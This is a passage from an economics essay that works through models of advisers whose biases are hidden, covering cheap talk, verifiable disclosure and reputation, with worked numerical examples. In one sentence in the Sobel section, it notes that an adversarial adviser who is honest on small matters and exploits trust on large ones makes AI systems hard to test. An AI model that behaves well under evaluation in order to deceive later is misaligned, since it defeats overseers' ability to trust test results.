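The loss rises quickly at first. A shift from even odds to 60:40 raises the patient's loss by about half, because the fine-grained recommendations depend on the two corrections cancelling exactly. A weak clue about a doctor's leanings, such as the kind of clinic he works in, can therefore cause some of the harm of full disclosure.

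With a bias of 0.3, the doctor can still inform the patient when the odds strongly favour one direction. If he is equally likely to lean either way and there are only two messages, the patient responds to "mild" with 0.34 and to "serious" with 0.66. An upward-leaning doctor who sees a state of 0.1 wants 0.4, which is much closer to 0.34, so he says "mild". The patient loses 0.058. Her loss rises to 0.061 if three doctors in four lean upward and to 0.074 if 95% do, which is still less than the 0.083 under disclosure. For any bias below 1/2, an equilibrium with two informative messages exists whatever the odds, as long as both directions are possible. If she is certain of the direction, communication ends once the bias reaches 1/4.

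Hiding the bias can make both types of doctor more informative even when their opposite biases differ in size. Suppose the doctor is equally likely to lean downward by 0.1 or upward by 0.2. The mean bias is 0.05, and an equilibrium with three messages exists. The patient's loss is 0.036 with the upward-leaning doctor and 0.020 with the downward-leaning one. If she knew the doctor's bias, the losses would be 0.061 and 0.031. Li and Madarasz likewise found that hiding the bias may make even the less biased type more precise if the two lean in different directions.

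They also identified situations in which equilibrium revelation allows meaningful communication that mandatory disclosure would prevent. In one, the expert is equally likely to lean downward by 0.3 or upward by 0.6. Either bias would make advice worthless if the receiver knew it. When she does not know it, the upward-leaning expert always says "high", and the downward-leaning expert says "low" unless the state is above about 0.78. "Low" reveals that the expert leans downward but still gives the receiver some information about the state, and her loss falls from 0.083 to 0.076.

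This works because "high" raises the receiver's estimate only to 0.57, as she knows that it often comes from an expert who would say it in any state. A downward-leaning expert can therefore say "high" about a very high state without leading her to take a much larger action than he wants. If she knew that he leaned downward, "high" would raise her estimate so much that he would never say it.

### Two biases in the same direction

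A client may know that a financial adviser will recommend too much of a product but not how strongly the adviser favours it. Because every possible bias is upward, the mean bias is positive and the adviser cannot make precise recommendations. Hiding the size of the bias can still help, but much less than when the adviser may lean either way.

With two messages, "low" and "high", the rule for the gaps gives an equation for the averaged cutoff x:

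(1 − 2x)(1 + σ²/(x(1 − x))) = 4b̄.

If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, then b̄ is 0.15, σ² is 0.0025 and x is about 0.205. The less biased adviser switches to "high" at 0.255 and the more biased one at 0.155. The client chooses 0.11 after "low" and 0.60 after "high". No equilibrium has three informative messages, because each interval would have to be 0.6 longer than the one before.

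For biases of 0.1 and 0.3, b̄ is 0.2, σ² is 0.01 and x is about 0.132. Again, an equilibrium can have at most two messages. The table compares each adviser in these equilibria with the same adviser under disclosure.

| Possible biases | Adviser | Switches to "high" at, bias private | Switches to "high" at, bias disclosed | Client's loss, bias private | Client's loss, bias disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
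| 0.1 or 0.2 | Bias 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 or 0.2 | Bias 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 or 0.2 | Average | | | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | Bias 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | Bias 0.3 | 0.03 | no communication | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | Average | | | 0.059 | 0.057 |

In both cases, the more biased adviser communicates better when his bias is private. When he says "high", the client allows that he may be a less biased adviser, who would say it only about higher states. She also responds to "low" less drastically than she would if she knew he was strongly biased, so he is willing to say it more often. The client's uncertainty hurts the less biased adviser. She suspects him of exaggerating more than he does, and he responds by exaggerating more.

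With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the improvement outweighs the damage because the loss grows with the square of the bias. For two messages and a known bias b, the loss is 1/48 + b². Making a strongly biased adviser behave as if he were a little less biased therefore reduces the loss by more than making a mildly biased one behave as if he were a little more biased increases it.

The average of b² is the squared mean plus the variance, so the client's expected loss under disclosure is 1/48 + b̄² + σ² when both advisers use two messages. Under nondisclosure, her expected loss is at most about 1/48 + b̄² + σ²/2 when the variance is small, so nondisclosure removes roughly half of the loss due to the variance. She gains so little in this example because the variance is only 0.0025.

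Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example that can be used to check these calculations, with a 60% chance that the bias is 1/5 and a 40% chance that it is 1/6. They put the two experts' cutoffs at 0.113 and 0.146, but they weight the experts by their prior odds after every message, although the more biased one sends "low" less often. With Bayes' rule, the cutoffs are 0.114 and 0.148, and the receiver's loss still rounds to the 0.056 that they report. Disclosure would raise her loss only slightly, from 0.0556 to 0.0559, because the two biases are so close together.

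### When disclosure helps

If the larger of the two biases is 0.3, disclosure is better for the client. A client who knows that her adviser's bias is above 1/4 ignores him, so a bias of 5 does her no more harm than one of 0.3. When she doesn't know which adviser she has, a larger bias continues to hurt her, because she must also discount what the less biased adviser says. If the two biases are equally likely and the smaller is 0.1, she does equally well with or without disclosure when the larger is about 0.28. The promoter who calls every stock "good" is an extreme case of this effect.

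Disclosure can also be better for the client when both possible advisers are fairly trustworthy, if it lets the less biased one speak much more precisely. Suppose the adviser's bias is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.12. Under disclosure, the less biased adviser can distinguish four ranges and the more biased one only two, and the client loses 0.022 on average. When the bias is private, both use the same three messages, and she loses 0.024. In the limiting case, one adviser is aligned with the client. He reveals everything when she knows he is aligned, so hiding his alignment cannot make him more informative.

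For the same reasons, biases in opposite directions do not by themselves make nondisclosure better. If an adviser is equally likely to lean downward by 0.01 or upward by 0.6, the client is nearly in the position of an investor facing either an honest analyst or a promoter. She loses 0.043 with disclosure but at least 0.057 without it, because the adviser with the large upward bias always pushes for the highest action available.

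In Jain and Roy's model, neither the expert nor the receiver knows the bias, and the expert speaks as if the bias equalled its mean. Applying that result to the three main examples separates the effect of the expert knowing the bias from the effect of the receiver knowing it.

| Possible biases, equal odds | Nobody knows the bias | Only the expert knows it | Both know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 downward or 0.1 upward | 0 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
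| 0.1 or 0.2 upward | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 upward | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.057 |

In the first two rows, the receiver does worse as more people know the bias, and in the third she does better. In the first case, the best adviser would be a doctor who did not yet know which treatment his hospital would reward, because he would expect no bias and tell the whole truth.

### Strategic experts, known odds and the choice of equilibrium

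These results depend on the expert adapting his words to what the receiver knows. Suppose instead that a doctor leans out of habit, and always recommends 0.1 above the state, or always 0.1 below it, whatever the patient does with his advice. If she knows the direction, she can subtract his error and lose nothing. If she does not, she can correct him only when his recommendation is so extreme that it reveals which way he leans, and she loses 0.008. Disclosure therefore helps her, and would do harm only if the doctor responded to her correction by exaggerating more.

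Some evidence suggests that people behave strategically. In Chung and Harbaugh's laboratory game, an expert recommends one of two products, and the customer may buy neither. Behaviour was largely consistent with cheap-talk models. But the game has only a few possible actions, so it does not test whether experts divide a continuous scale into intervals.

To detect advisers who reveal more than a strategic one would, Hasani Balyani and colleagues compare the number of ranges an adviser distinguishes with the most that any partition equilibrium allows. A smaller number proves little, since he may be playing a less informative equilibrium, but a substantially larger one shows that he is not playing any partition equilibrium. For example, if advisers with a disclosed bias of 0.1 reliably distinguished four ranges instead of two, the receiver's loss under disclosure would be much less than 0.031.

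The receiver also has to know the odds of each bias, and the expert has to know what the receiver believes. With opposite biases of 0.1, a mistake about the odds does no immediate damage. If a patient believes the odds are even and follows her doctor's recommendations, she loses 0.009 with either kind of doctor, even if nearly all doctors lean upward. But after enough cases, she may notice that patients like her tend to get too much treatment. Once she starts to subtract from what doctors recommend, they add to it, and their recommendations are no longer precise.

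Mistakes about how common each bias is matter more when both biases point the same way. Suppose the client thinks biases of 0.1 and 0.2 are equally common, and advisers tailor their advice to that belief. Nondisclosure is then better for her only if more than about 37% of advisers actually have the larger bias. If fewer do, she would gain from disclosure, because most advisers are only mildly biased and she discounts their advice too heavily. A regulator deciding whether to require disclosure would need to know how common each bias is, not just that conflicts of interest exist.

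The less biased adviser would also prefer disclosure in this case, since his loss is 0.051 when the client cannot identify him and 0.041 when she can. Telling her that his bias is small would not identify him, because the more biased adviser would say the same.

Finally, the comparison assumes that people play the best equilibrium under each rule. Jain and Roy defend this assumption when the bias is known, using Chen, Kartik and Sobel's No Incentive to Separate criterion. The criterion keeps an equilibrium only if an upward-biased expert who saw the lowest state would not gain by proving that the state is the lowest. In the uniform case, it selects the equilibrium with the most intervals. Jain and Roy's argument does not settle what people would do when only the expert knows the direction of the bias.

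The advantage of nondisclosure does not depend on people finding the finest equilibrium, though. With opposite biases of 0.1 or 0.3, two messages are enough to do better than disclosure. The advantage would disappear if uncertainty made the patient stop listening, because she would then lose 0.083 without disclosure and could only gain from learning the doctor's bias. It seems quite possible that a patient would stop listening after reading a vague warning that her doctor may have conflicts of interest.

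The choice of squared loss also matters. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise Li and Madarasz's result, a decision maker may prefer nondisclosure if her utility is concave enough, meaning that large errors hurt her disproportionately. With opposite biases of 0.1, however, disclosure hurts the patient even if she cares only about the average size of her errors. She would then lose 0.09 when the direction was private and 0.145 when it was disclosed. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds that disclosure can also hurt a decision maker outside cheap talk, when the expert may be uninformed and stay silent.

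## A salesperson who can stay silent but cannot lie

A homeowner asks a salesperson how large a solar power system she should install. He may have a survey of her roof that answers the question. He can withhold the survey, but forging one would be fraud, so anything he shows her is true. She does not know whether he earns more on large systems or his firm is trying to clear a stock of small ones.

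In cheap talk, the receiver has to allow for exaggeration. When information is verifiable, the homeowner can believe every fact she sees, but she has to interpret the salesperson's silence. Disclosing the salesperson's bias changes how she interprets it, sometimes for the worse.

### Why a known bias usually brings out every fact

Suppose she knows that the salesperson always has a survey and wants a system 0.1 larger than is best for her, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she responded to silence by choosing 0.5, he would show her any result above 0.5, because silence would get him a smaller system than the survey would. He would also show her any result below 0.3, because 0.5 would then be too large even for him. Silence would therefore mean a result between 0.3 and 0.5, and she should respond with 0.4. But then he would withhold only results between 0.2 and 0.4, and she should respond with 0.3.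 This continues until silence gets him the smallest possible system and he gains nothing from it. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling requires the homeowner to know that the salesperson has a survey. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, proved that full revelation is never an equilibrium when the sender may be uninformed and only he knows whether he is. A salesperson with an unwelcome survey can then stay silent, and the homeowner cannot tell whether he has one. The paper also shows that unravelling can fail when the scale has no end, because the receiver then has no worst state to assume.

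She must also know whether he wants a larger or smaller system. Suppose she doesn't, and every salesperson shows his survey. If she would respond to an unexpected silence with 0.5, a salesperson who wanted a larger system would hide a result of 0.45, and one who wanted a smaller system would hide 0.55. Responding with 0 instead would deter the first but encourage the second to hide any low result. Mezzetti (2020) showed in *Manipulative Disclosure* that full disclosure therefore fails even if the expert is always informed. Full disclosure is restored if the receiver knows the direction of the bias, even if she does not know its size.

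### Which facts the salesperson withholds

In the preliminary draft *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu combine uncertainty about the expert's bias with uncertainty about whether he knows the state. His bias is +b or −b, and he knows the state with probability q. If he knows it, he can report it exactly or say nothing. If he does not, he must stay silent, and he cannot prove that he has nothing to report.

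Let y be the action the receiver takes after silence. If the expert reveals the state, the receiver's action is b away from the expert's ideal, so the expert prefers silence whenever y is less than b away from that ideal. An upward-biased expert therefore withholds states between y − 2b and y, and a downward-biased one withholds states between y and y + 2b.

If the salesperson's bias is private, and both biases and all states are equally likely, the homeowner responds to silence by choosing 0.5. With b = 0.1, the upward-biased salesperson hides results from 0.3 to 0.5 and the downward-biased one hides results from 0.5 to 0.7. These ranges are symmetric around 0.5, so silence gives the homeowner no reason to move away from the average. Choosing 0.5 is also the best response to a salesperson who has no survey.

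Suppose instead that she knows he leans upward and that he has a survey 90% of the time. She can no longer explain his silence by supposing that he is hiding a high result. In equilibrium, she responds to silence with 0.32, and he withholds results between 0.12 and 0.32. He has no survey in 10% of cases and hides one in another 18%, so he has no survey in 36% of the cases where he stays silent. The average state is 0.5 when he has no survey and 0.22 when he hides one, so the average across all silences is 0.32.

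Her estimate is right on average but too low when the salesperson really has no survey. She should then choose 0.5, but she chooses 0.32 because she suspects him of hiding bad news.

| Chance he is informed | Bias | Response to silence | Upward type withholds | Downward type withholds | Homeowner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Private | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.0107 |
| 90% | Disclosed | 0.32 or 0.68 | 0.12 to 0.32 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.0140 |
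| 99% | Private | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.0035 |
| 99% | Disclosed | 0.09 or 0.91 | 0 to 0.09 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.0028 |

At 90%, disclosure doesn't help her when the salesperson is informed. With or without it, he hides a range of width 0.2 and her loss is 0.0027. When he is uninformed, disclosure raises her loss from 0.083 to 0.116.

When 99% of salespeople are informed, disclosing the bias makes her so suspicious that she responds to an upward-biased salesperson's silence with 0.09. He can then hide only results between 0, the bottom of the scale, and 0.09, so her loss with an informed salesperson falls to 0.0003. Her loss with an uninformed one triples to 0.25, but she meets one only 1% of the time.

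The salesperson does worse under disclosure, so Li and Liu conclude that he would not reveal his bias voluntarily. At 90%, an informed salesperson does equally well under either rule, and only an uninformed one does worse under disclosure.

The upward-biased salesperson whose motive she knows hides moderately low results at 90% but shows her the lowest ones. Hummel and colleagues predict the same pattern for company managers whose interests are close to investors' interests. A manager who wants the highest possible share price would instead withhold the worst news and disclose moderately bad news. What an adviser leaves out may therefore be a clue to how extreme his motives are.

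### When it helps to know the salesperson's bias

With uniform states and equal odds, the receiver's loss under a private bias is

(1 − q)/12 + 8qb³/3.

The first term is her loss from experts who know nothing, and the second is her loss from those who hide something. As long as the withheld range does not reach the end of the scale, disclosure leaves both terms unchanged and adds

4q²b⁴/(1 − q),

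which is the cost of misreading an uninformed expert's silence. Disclosure starts to help only when the bias is large enough, or the expert informed often enough, for the end of the scale to shorten the withheld range considerably. For a bias of 0.1, the switch comes when he is informed about 98.6% of the time. If he is informed half of the time, disclosure hurts for any bias below about 0.23. At 90% the limit is about 0.17, and at 99% it is 0.09.

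This partly reverses the cheap-talk result of Li and Madarasz, who found that disclosure could hurt even though the expert always knew the state. When facts are verifiable and the salesperson always has a survey, disclosing his bias leads him to reveal everything and can only help the homeowner. Disclosure hurts her only because he might not have a survey to show.

She would do better if she also knew whether he had a survey. At q = 0.9, her loss would then fall to 0.0083, less than under either rule in the table. This is because an informed salesperson with a known bias would reveal everything, and she would respond to an uninformed one with 0.5. A record of which tests an adviser has run could therefore make it useful to disclose his commission where disclosure would otherwise do harm.

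Partial knowledge of the bias has an intermediate effect. If three salespeople in four lean upward, the homeowner responds to silence with 0.41 and loses 0.0115 at q = 0.9, less than the 0.0140 she loses under disclosure. Nondisclosure can also be better for her when both possible biases point the same way. If the salesperson's upward bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.1, she loses 0.0109 when it is private and 0.0114 when she knows it. She responds to silence with 0.39 if she does not know his bias, and with either 0.455 or 0.32, depending on the bias, if she does. Because losses are squared, using two different responses raises her average loss when he is uninformed.

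These comparisons depend on the assumption that all states are equally likely. Li and Liu give an example in which middling states are more common and disclosure can help even when the withheld range does not reach either end. Disclosure moves that range towards rarer states, so the expert withholds information less often.

They also assume that people draw the right conclusion from silence, although there is evidence that clients are often not suspicious enough. Li and Liu suggest that this naivety may favour nondisclosure, since unravelling depends on suspicion. But if clients were naive about silence, disclosure would neither harm nor help them. A homeowner who always responded to silence with 0.5 would lose 0.0107 at q = 0.9 whether or not she knew the salesperson's bias.

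### A salesperson who can give a range

Instead of disclosing everything or staying silent, many sellers can say something true but vague, such as that the best system is "between 0.5 and 0.7" on the scale. Mezzetti assumes that the expert always knows the true state and allows him to report any range that contains it.

Vagueness gives the salesperson more influence when the homeowner does not know the direction of his bias. With a bias of 0.1, an upward-biased salesperson who sees 0.5 can report a range from 0.5 to 0.7. A downward-biased one who sees 0.7 can report the same range. She cannot tell them apart, so she chooses 0.6, which is what each of them wants. If the scale has no ends, every salesperson can get the choice he wants this way, and her loss is always 0.01. Her loss was 0.0027 when an always-informed salesperson could only reveal everything or nothing. Disclosing the direction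 of his bias would reduce her loss to zero in both cases.

A higher average bias helps the receiver in Mezzetti's model. Suppose that biases are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, again on a scale without ends. Every expert gets his ideal action, and the receiver loses 0.0033. If biases are instead spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.2, her loss falls to 0.0015, because there are now too few downward-biased experts for the strongly upward-biased ones to hide among. Any expert with a bias above 0.027 can move her action only 0.027 above the state. When facts are verifiable, she can use a clear tendency in one direction to interpret a vague report. In cheap talk, by contrast, she gains when biases are more evenly balanced.

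### An adviser who sets his rule in advance

In these models, the expert decides what to reveal after seeing the facts. *Advisors with hidden motives* (Onuchic, 2025) instead studies an adviser who commits in advance to a rule for showing evidence to a potential buyer. The buyer knows neither the product's value nor how much the adviser earns from selling it. The adviser wants to sell as often as possible, but he also wants to steer sales towards the products that earn him the most.

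Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the adviser's commission is equally likely to be $100 or $300. The buyer always buys a product she knows is good and never buys one she knows is bad. If she thinks good and bad are equally likely, she buys half the time. The adviser would earn $100 on average whether he always showed her the evidence or never did.

He can do better by hiding evidence selectively. He stays silent when a high-commission product is bad or a low-commission product is good, and shows the evidence in the other two cases. The product is then equally likely to be good or bad when he is silent, so the buyer still buys half the time when she hears nothing. He sells no more products than before, but three quarters of his sales now carry the high commission, and he earns $125 on average.

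If a regulator makes the salesperson reveal his commission, the buyer can interpret his silence about high-commission and low-commission products separately. He can no longer steer her toward the high-commission ones, so he cares only about how often she buys. If an unsure buyer buys 60% of the time, he shows her nothing, because evidence would reduce his sales to 50%. If an unsure buyer buys only 40% of the time, he shows her everything. With a quadratic demand curve through these points, his best rule when his commission is hidden is to show evidence half of the time in both cases. Revealing his commission therefore reduces the evidence the buyer sees in the first case and increases it in the second.

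The first demand curve is concave, so sales rise quickly as a doubtful buyer becomes less doubtful and then level off. The second is convex. More generally, Onuchic found that the curvature of demand determines whether transparency about motives leads to more evidence. In an earlier version, Onuchic (2021) added that transparency can discourage the adviser from acquiring evidence.

This result requires the adviser to commit to his rule. An adviser who learns that a low-commission product is good would want to break it, because showing the evidence would earn him $100 for certain, while silence would earn him $50 on average. Onuchic found that if he cannot commit, transparency leads him to disclose everything. A retailer with a fixed policy on which test results it displays may be able to commit, but a salesperson in a customer's home probably can't. For the salesperson, the possibility that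 he has no evidence seems a more plausible reason for transparency to backfire than the shape of demand.

### Several salespeople and the cost of proof

A homeowner who distrusts one salesperson can ask another. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) found that adding a second salesperson can make the first less forthcoming if providing proof is burdensome, for example because it requires preparing documents or revealing trade secrets. In their model, each sender receives a separate signal about whether a claim is true and wants the receiver to believe it either as strongly or as weakly as possible.

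A sender who has to pay for disclosure stays silent unless his evidence would move the receiver's belief far enough to justify the cost. When an upward-biased sender is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, his belief is therefore higher than the one she would form after his silence. He expects other people's evidence to pull her towards what he knows, which means upwards, so he can avoid the cost and rely partly on them. A downward-biased sender likewise expects their evidence to pull her down, as he wants. Both kinds disclose less when they expect more evidence from others, so the argument still holds if the receiver does not know which kind she is facing. If hiding evidence is costly instead, perhaps because of fines, each sender discloses more when he expects more evidence from others.

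Kartik and colleagues only sketch this argument for private biases, and their formal results assume that the receiver knows the biases. In one of their examples with known biases, two senders who lean in opposite directions each have evidence 80% of the time. Disclosing it is worthwhile for a sender only if it leaves the receiver's belief more than 36 percentage points closer to what he wants than silence would. A single sender discloses both of his favourable signals, but with two senders, each discloses only his most favourable one. The receiver's loss rises from 0.186 to 0.190, so the second sender's evidence does not quite make up for what the first now withholds.

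## An adviser who wants to be believed next time

A homeowner may buy only one solar power system in her life, but an investor can follow the same analyst for years and compare his forecasts with what companies later earned. The investor can learn something about the analyst's bias from this record, even if no rule makes him disclose it. The investors Blanes i Vidal studied seem to have used records this way. But an analyst who expects investors to check his record may change what he says, which can make his advice better or worse.

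### A hostile adviser who tells the truth at first

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied when to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the receiver wants. An enemy may give accurate advice for a while so that the receiver believes him when he lies.

Suppose the receiver makes two decisions. In each, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser knows which. The receiver loses the squared distance between her action and the state. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend and a 20% chance that he is an enemy, who wants her losses to be as large as possible. After the first decision, she finds out whether he told the truth.

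At the second decision, an enemy no longer has a reason to protect his reputation, so he lies. She allows for this by choosing 0.8 when he reports 1 and 0.2 when he reports 0, and she loses 0.64 when he lies. If she had already caught him lying, she would ignore him, choose 0.5 and lose only 0.25. Telling the truth at the first decision therefore gains him 0.39 at the second. Lying at the first decision gains him at most 1, her loss if she believes him completely. If the second decision is more than about 2.6 times as important as the first, an enemy always tells the truth the first time.

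She then gets perfect advice on the small decision but learns nothing about her adviser, because a friend and an enemy would both tell the truth. If the second decision is only twice as important, an enemy tells the truth on the first about 77% of the time, and a truthful report raises her trust from 80% to 84%. A good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence about large ones, which also makes it harder to test AI systems. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the typical pattern in such models is early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

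Disclosing the adviser's motive would protect the receiver here. If the second decision is three times as important as the first, she loses 0.48 in total when the motive is private, and 0.20 on average when she knows it. Still, Sobel's theory helps explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, since even an enemy provides useful services while he is building trust.

### When an error may be honest

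In this example, one lie exposes the enemy because a friend is never wrong. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to people whose information is noisy, such as company insiders and market gurus. As Gelsomini describes the model, insiders may make false announcements and trade on the resulting mispricing. Since honest forecasters also make mistakes, investors cannot tell whether a wrong forecast was a lie.

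Suppose an honest commentator is right 75% of the time, while a dishonest one reverses half of his forecasts and so is right 50% of the time. If investors are 80% sure that a commentator is honest, a wrong forecast lowers their trust to 67% and a correct one raises it to 86%. A dishonest commentator would make about 30 forecasts on average before investors' trust fell to 5%. He could also regain some trust by telling the truth for a while. Benabou and Laroque found that such commentators can manipulate prices repeatedly without investors fully finding them out. They suggest that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary, which would remove the motive to lie instead of relying on investors to detect lies.

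A biased adviser also has to decide which advice to falsify. Wang (2009), in *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts*, modelled an analyst who rates stocks repeatedly and loses credibility when he misrepresents one. Because any false rating damages his reputation, when he gives one he chooses the rating that raises the price most. He therefore rates most stocks honestly but sometimes gives the highest rating to stocks of very low value. Morgan and Stocken's one-shot model predicts that biased and honest analysts will differ in every rating category. Wang found a difference only in "strong buy" recommendations, which fits the repeated model better.

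### Why an aligned adviser may misreport

Sobel assumed that a good adviser tells the truth, as did Benabou and Laroque. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) lets the good adviser choose his words strategically too. In its opening example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If he says so, a policy maker will think it more likely that he is racist and discount his advice on other issues. He may therefore recommend affirmative action against his own judgement, even if he cares about his reputation only because he wants people to listen to his later advice.

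Morris's model also covers an official who chooses the size of a subsidy, a. The state θ is 1 if the subsidy would serve the public and 0 if it would not, with equal probability. An expert receives a signal of the state that is correct with probability γ, strictly between 1/2 and 1, and then advises "for" or "against". The official loses (a − θ)², so she sets a equal to her probability that θ is 1.

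With probability λ the expert is aligned and shares the official's aims. Otherwise he is misaligned and always wants the largest possible subsidy. After she decides, the official sees whether the subsidy served the public and revises her trust in the expert. He then advises her on a second, unrelated subsidy.

In the informative equilibrium at the second and last decision, experts behave like the analysts in the last period of Meng's model: an aligned one reports his signal and a misaligned one always says "for". The official therefore responds to "against" with 1 − γ. When she hears "for", she chooses

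(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ),

which rises with her trust, λ. Both types therefore want to enter the second decision with a good reputation. The misaligned expert wants a larger subsidy, and the aligned expert wants her to act on a favourable signal when he has one.

Suppose an aligned expert again reports his signal at the first decision. A misaligned expert must then say "for" more often than an aligned one. Otherwise, saying "for" would not hurt his reputation, and he would always say it. Because "for" is more likely to come from a misaligned expert whatever the state, saying it lowers the expert's reputation even if the subsidy turns out well, and saying "against" raises it even if his advice was wrong.

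An aligned expert with an unfavourable signal has no dilemma, since honesty also improves his reputation. If his signal is favourable, honesty leads to a better decision now but makes the official less likely to believe him later.

### When advice becomes uninformative

Suppose γ is 3/4, λ is 1/2, and a misaligned expert cares equally about the two decisions. He then says "for" both times. If an aligned expert is honest, the official's first choice is about 0.58 after "for" and 0.25 after "against". The table shows how the expert's first piece of advice affects his influence on the second decision.

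| First advice | Was it right? | Official's trust afterwards | Subsidy if he next says "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Against" | Either way | 100% | 0.75 |
| "For" | Yes | 43% | 0.57 |
| "For" | No | 20% | 0.53 |

An aligned expert with a favourable signal would like a subsidy of 0.75. Saying "for" gets him 0.58 and saying "against" gets him 0.25, so honesty reduces his expected loss on the first decision by 0.222. Saying "against" would reduce his expected loss on the second decision by about 0.0186, because the official would then fully believe him. So he is willing to be honest unless the second decision is more than about 12 times as important to him as the first.

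Above that point, he cannot settle on misreporting only occasionally. Suppose the official expected him to report a favourable signal truthfully only 80% of the time. A report of "for" would then be more likely to come from a misaligned expert, so it would move her less and hurt his reputation more. He would then prefer to misreport even if the second decision were only about seven times as important. The more he misreports, the stronger his reason to do so. If he always said "against", only misaligned experts would say "for", and saying it would no longer persuade her to raise the subsidy. They would then have no reason to say it either, so only babbling remains.

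Morris proved that this happens in general when the second decision is important enough relative to the first. An aligned expert who cares more about proving himself becomes less able to do so, because his words affect the subsidy only if the official believes them. As the official stops believing "against", saying it sacrifices less and less, so it is weaker evidence that the expert is aligned. If he could set the subsidy himself, he could prove that he was aligned by setting it low enough.

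The threshold of 12 depends on the official's initial trust. It rises to about 84 if she is 90% sure that the expert is aligned, because one piece of advice then does little to change her opinion of him, and falls below 7 if she is only 10% sure. The threshold also depends on how much a misaligned expert cares about the second decision. If it matters ten times as much to him as the first, he says "for" after only 29% of unfavourable signals. "Against" then raises the official's trust to just 58%, and an aligned expert stays honest until the second decision matters about 48 times as much to him as the first.

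In this model, the expert's concern for reputation can keep information from reaching the official, but it cannot make subsidies too high or too low on average, because the official allows for the expert's incentives. The damage is also limited because babbling is guaranteed only when the current decision matters little compared with the future. But there can be many small decisions, and an expert at the start of a long career might have reason to misreport on many of them.

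The result also requires the official to know which way a misaligned expert is biased. If the misaligned expert is instead an enemy of the kind Sobel studied, telling the truth does not harm an aligned expert's reputation, so there is an equilibrium in which he is always honest. The same is true if misaligned experts are equally likely to favour either side and there are only two signals. With more signals, Morris expects advice to cluster in the middle, because extreme advice in either direction would look biased.

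### Reputation compared with disclosure

Morris identifies three effects of letting the official learn from past advice. Misaligned experts may give less biased advice to protect their reputations, which Morris calls the discipline effect. The official also learns whom to trust at the second decision, which is the sorting effect. The political correctness effect works against these gains, because information is lost when aligned experts misreport.

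None of the three would arise under mandatory disclosure. An aligned expert could speak freely, and the official would ignore a misaligned one. The table compares the official's average losses when γ is 3/4 and the two types are equally likely.

| Situation | Loss on first decision | Loss on second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bias disclosed | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Bias private, both types weigh the two decisions equally | 0.229 | 0.225 |
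| Bias private, second decision 10 times as important to a misaligned expert, aligned expert honest | 0.203 | 0.229 |
| Bias private, second decision more than 12 times as important to an aligned expert, equally important to a misaligned one | 0.250 | 0.229 |

Disclosure is most useful in the last case, where an aligned expert would otherwise hide what he knows to look unbiased. But it makes advice on the first decision worse when a misaligned expert cares a lot about the future. While his bias is private, such an expert tells the truth about most unfavourable signals to protect his reputation, which disclosure would take away. If both decisions are equally important to the official, her total loss in that case is 0.432 when the bias is private and 0.438 when it is disclosed. Disclosure is better for her if the second decision is more than about 1.5 times as important as the first.

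### Lies that help the receiver choose an adviser

When biased advisers tell the truth to protect their reputations, the receiver gets better advice now but cannot find out who is biased. Pavesi and Scotti (2019) argue in *Good Lies* that she may therefore be better off if some biased advisers lie. In their model, the receiver is a politician who is unsure of an adviser's ability and integrity. She sees how his first recommendation turned out, then decides whether to keep him. If all advisers report truthfully, she learns a lot about their ability but nothing about their integrity.

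Suppose half of all advisers are skilled and right 90% of the time, while the others are right 50% of the time. Half are biased in favour of reform, independently of skill. The politician gains 1 from a good reform, loses 1 from a bad one and gets 0 if she does nothing. She keeps an adviser who was right and otherwise replaces him with a new one from the same pool. At the second decision, biased advisers always recommend reform, so only skilled, unbiased ones are useful to her.

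If every adviser is honest at first, her next adviser has a 30% chance of being skilled and unbiased. If biased advisers always recommend reform at first, they are wrong more often, so she replaces more of them and the chance rises to 32.5%. The expected value of advice on the second decision rises from 0.12 to 0.13, but the expected value of advice on the first falls from 0.20 to 0.10. In this example, the lies benefit her only if the second decision is more than ten times as important as the first.

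Pavesi and Scotti found that the benefit also requires biased advisers to lie more than unbiased ones. If only unbiased advisers misreport, to prove their integrity, the politician chooses advisers no better than she would if everyone were honest, because she becomes less likely to keep a skilled, unbiased one. Advisers must also care only mildly about their careers, since stronger career concerns make everyone truthful. A policy that makes advisers care more about their reputations can therefore hurt a politician who cares mainly about future decisions.

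In Morris's model, strong reputational concerns end communication. Pavesi and Scotti partly contradict this. They found that informative advice survives strong concerns if the receiver is also unsure of the adviser's ability, because an adviser who misreports to look unbiased then risks looking incompetent. They argue that Morris's result depends on the receiver being unsure only about bias. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that reputational concerns can even lead unbiased experts to deliberately take politically incorrect positions.

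### What a reputation requires

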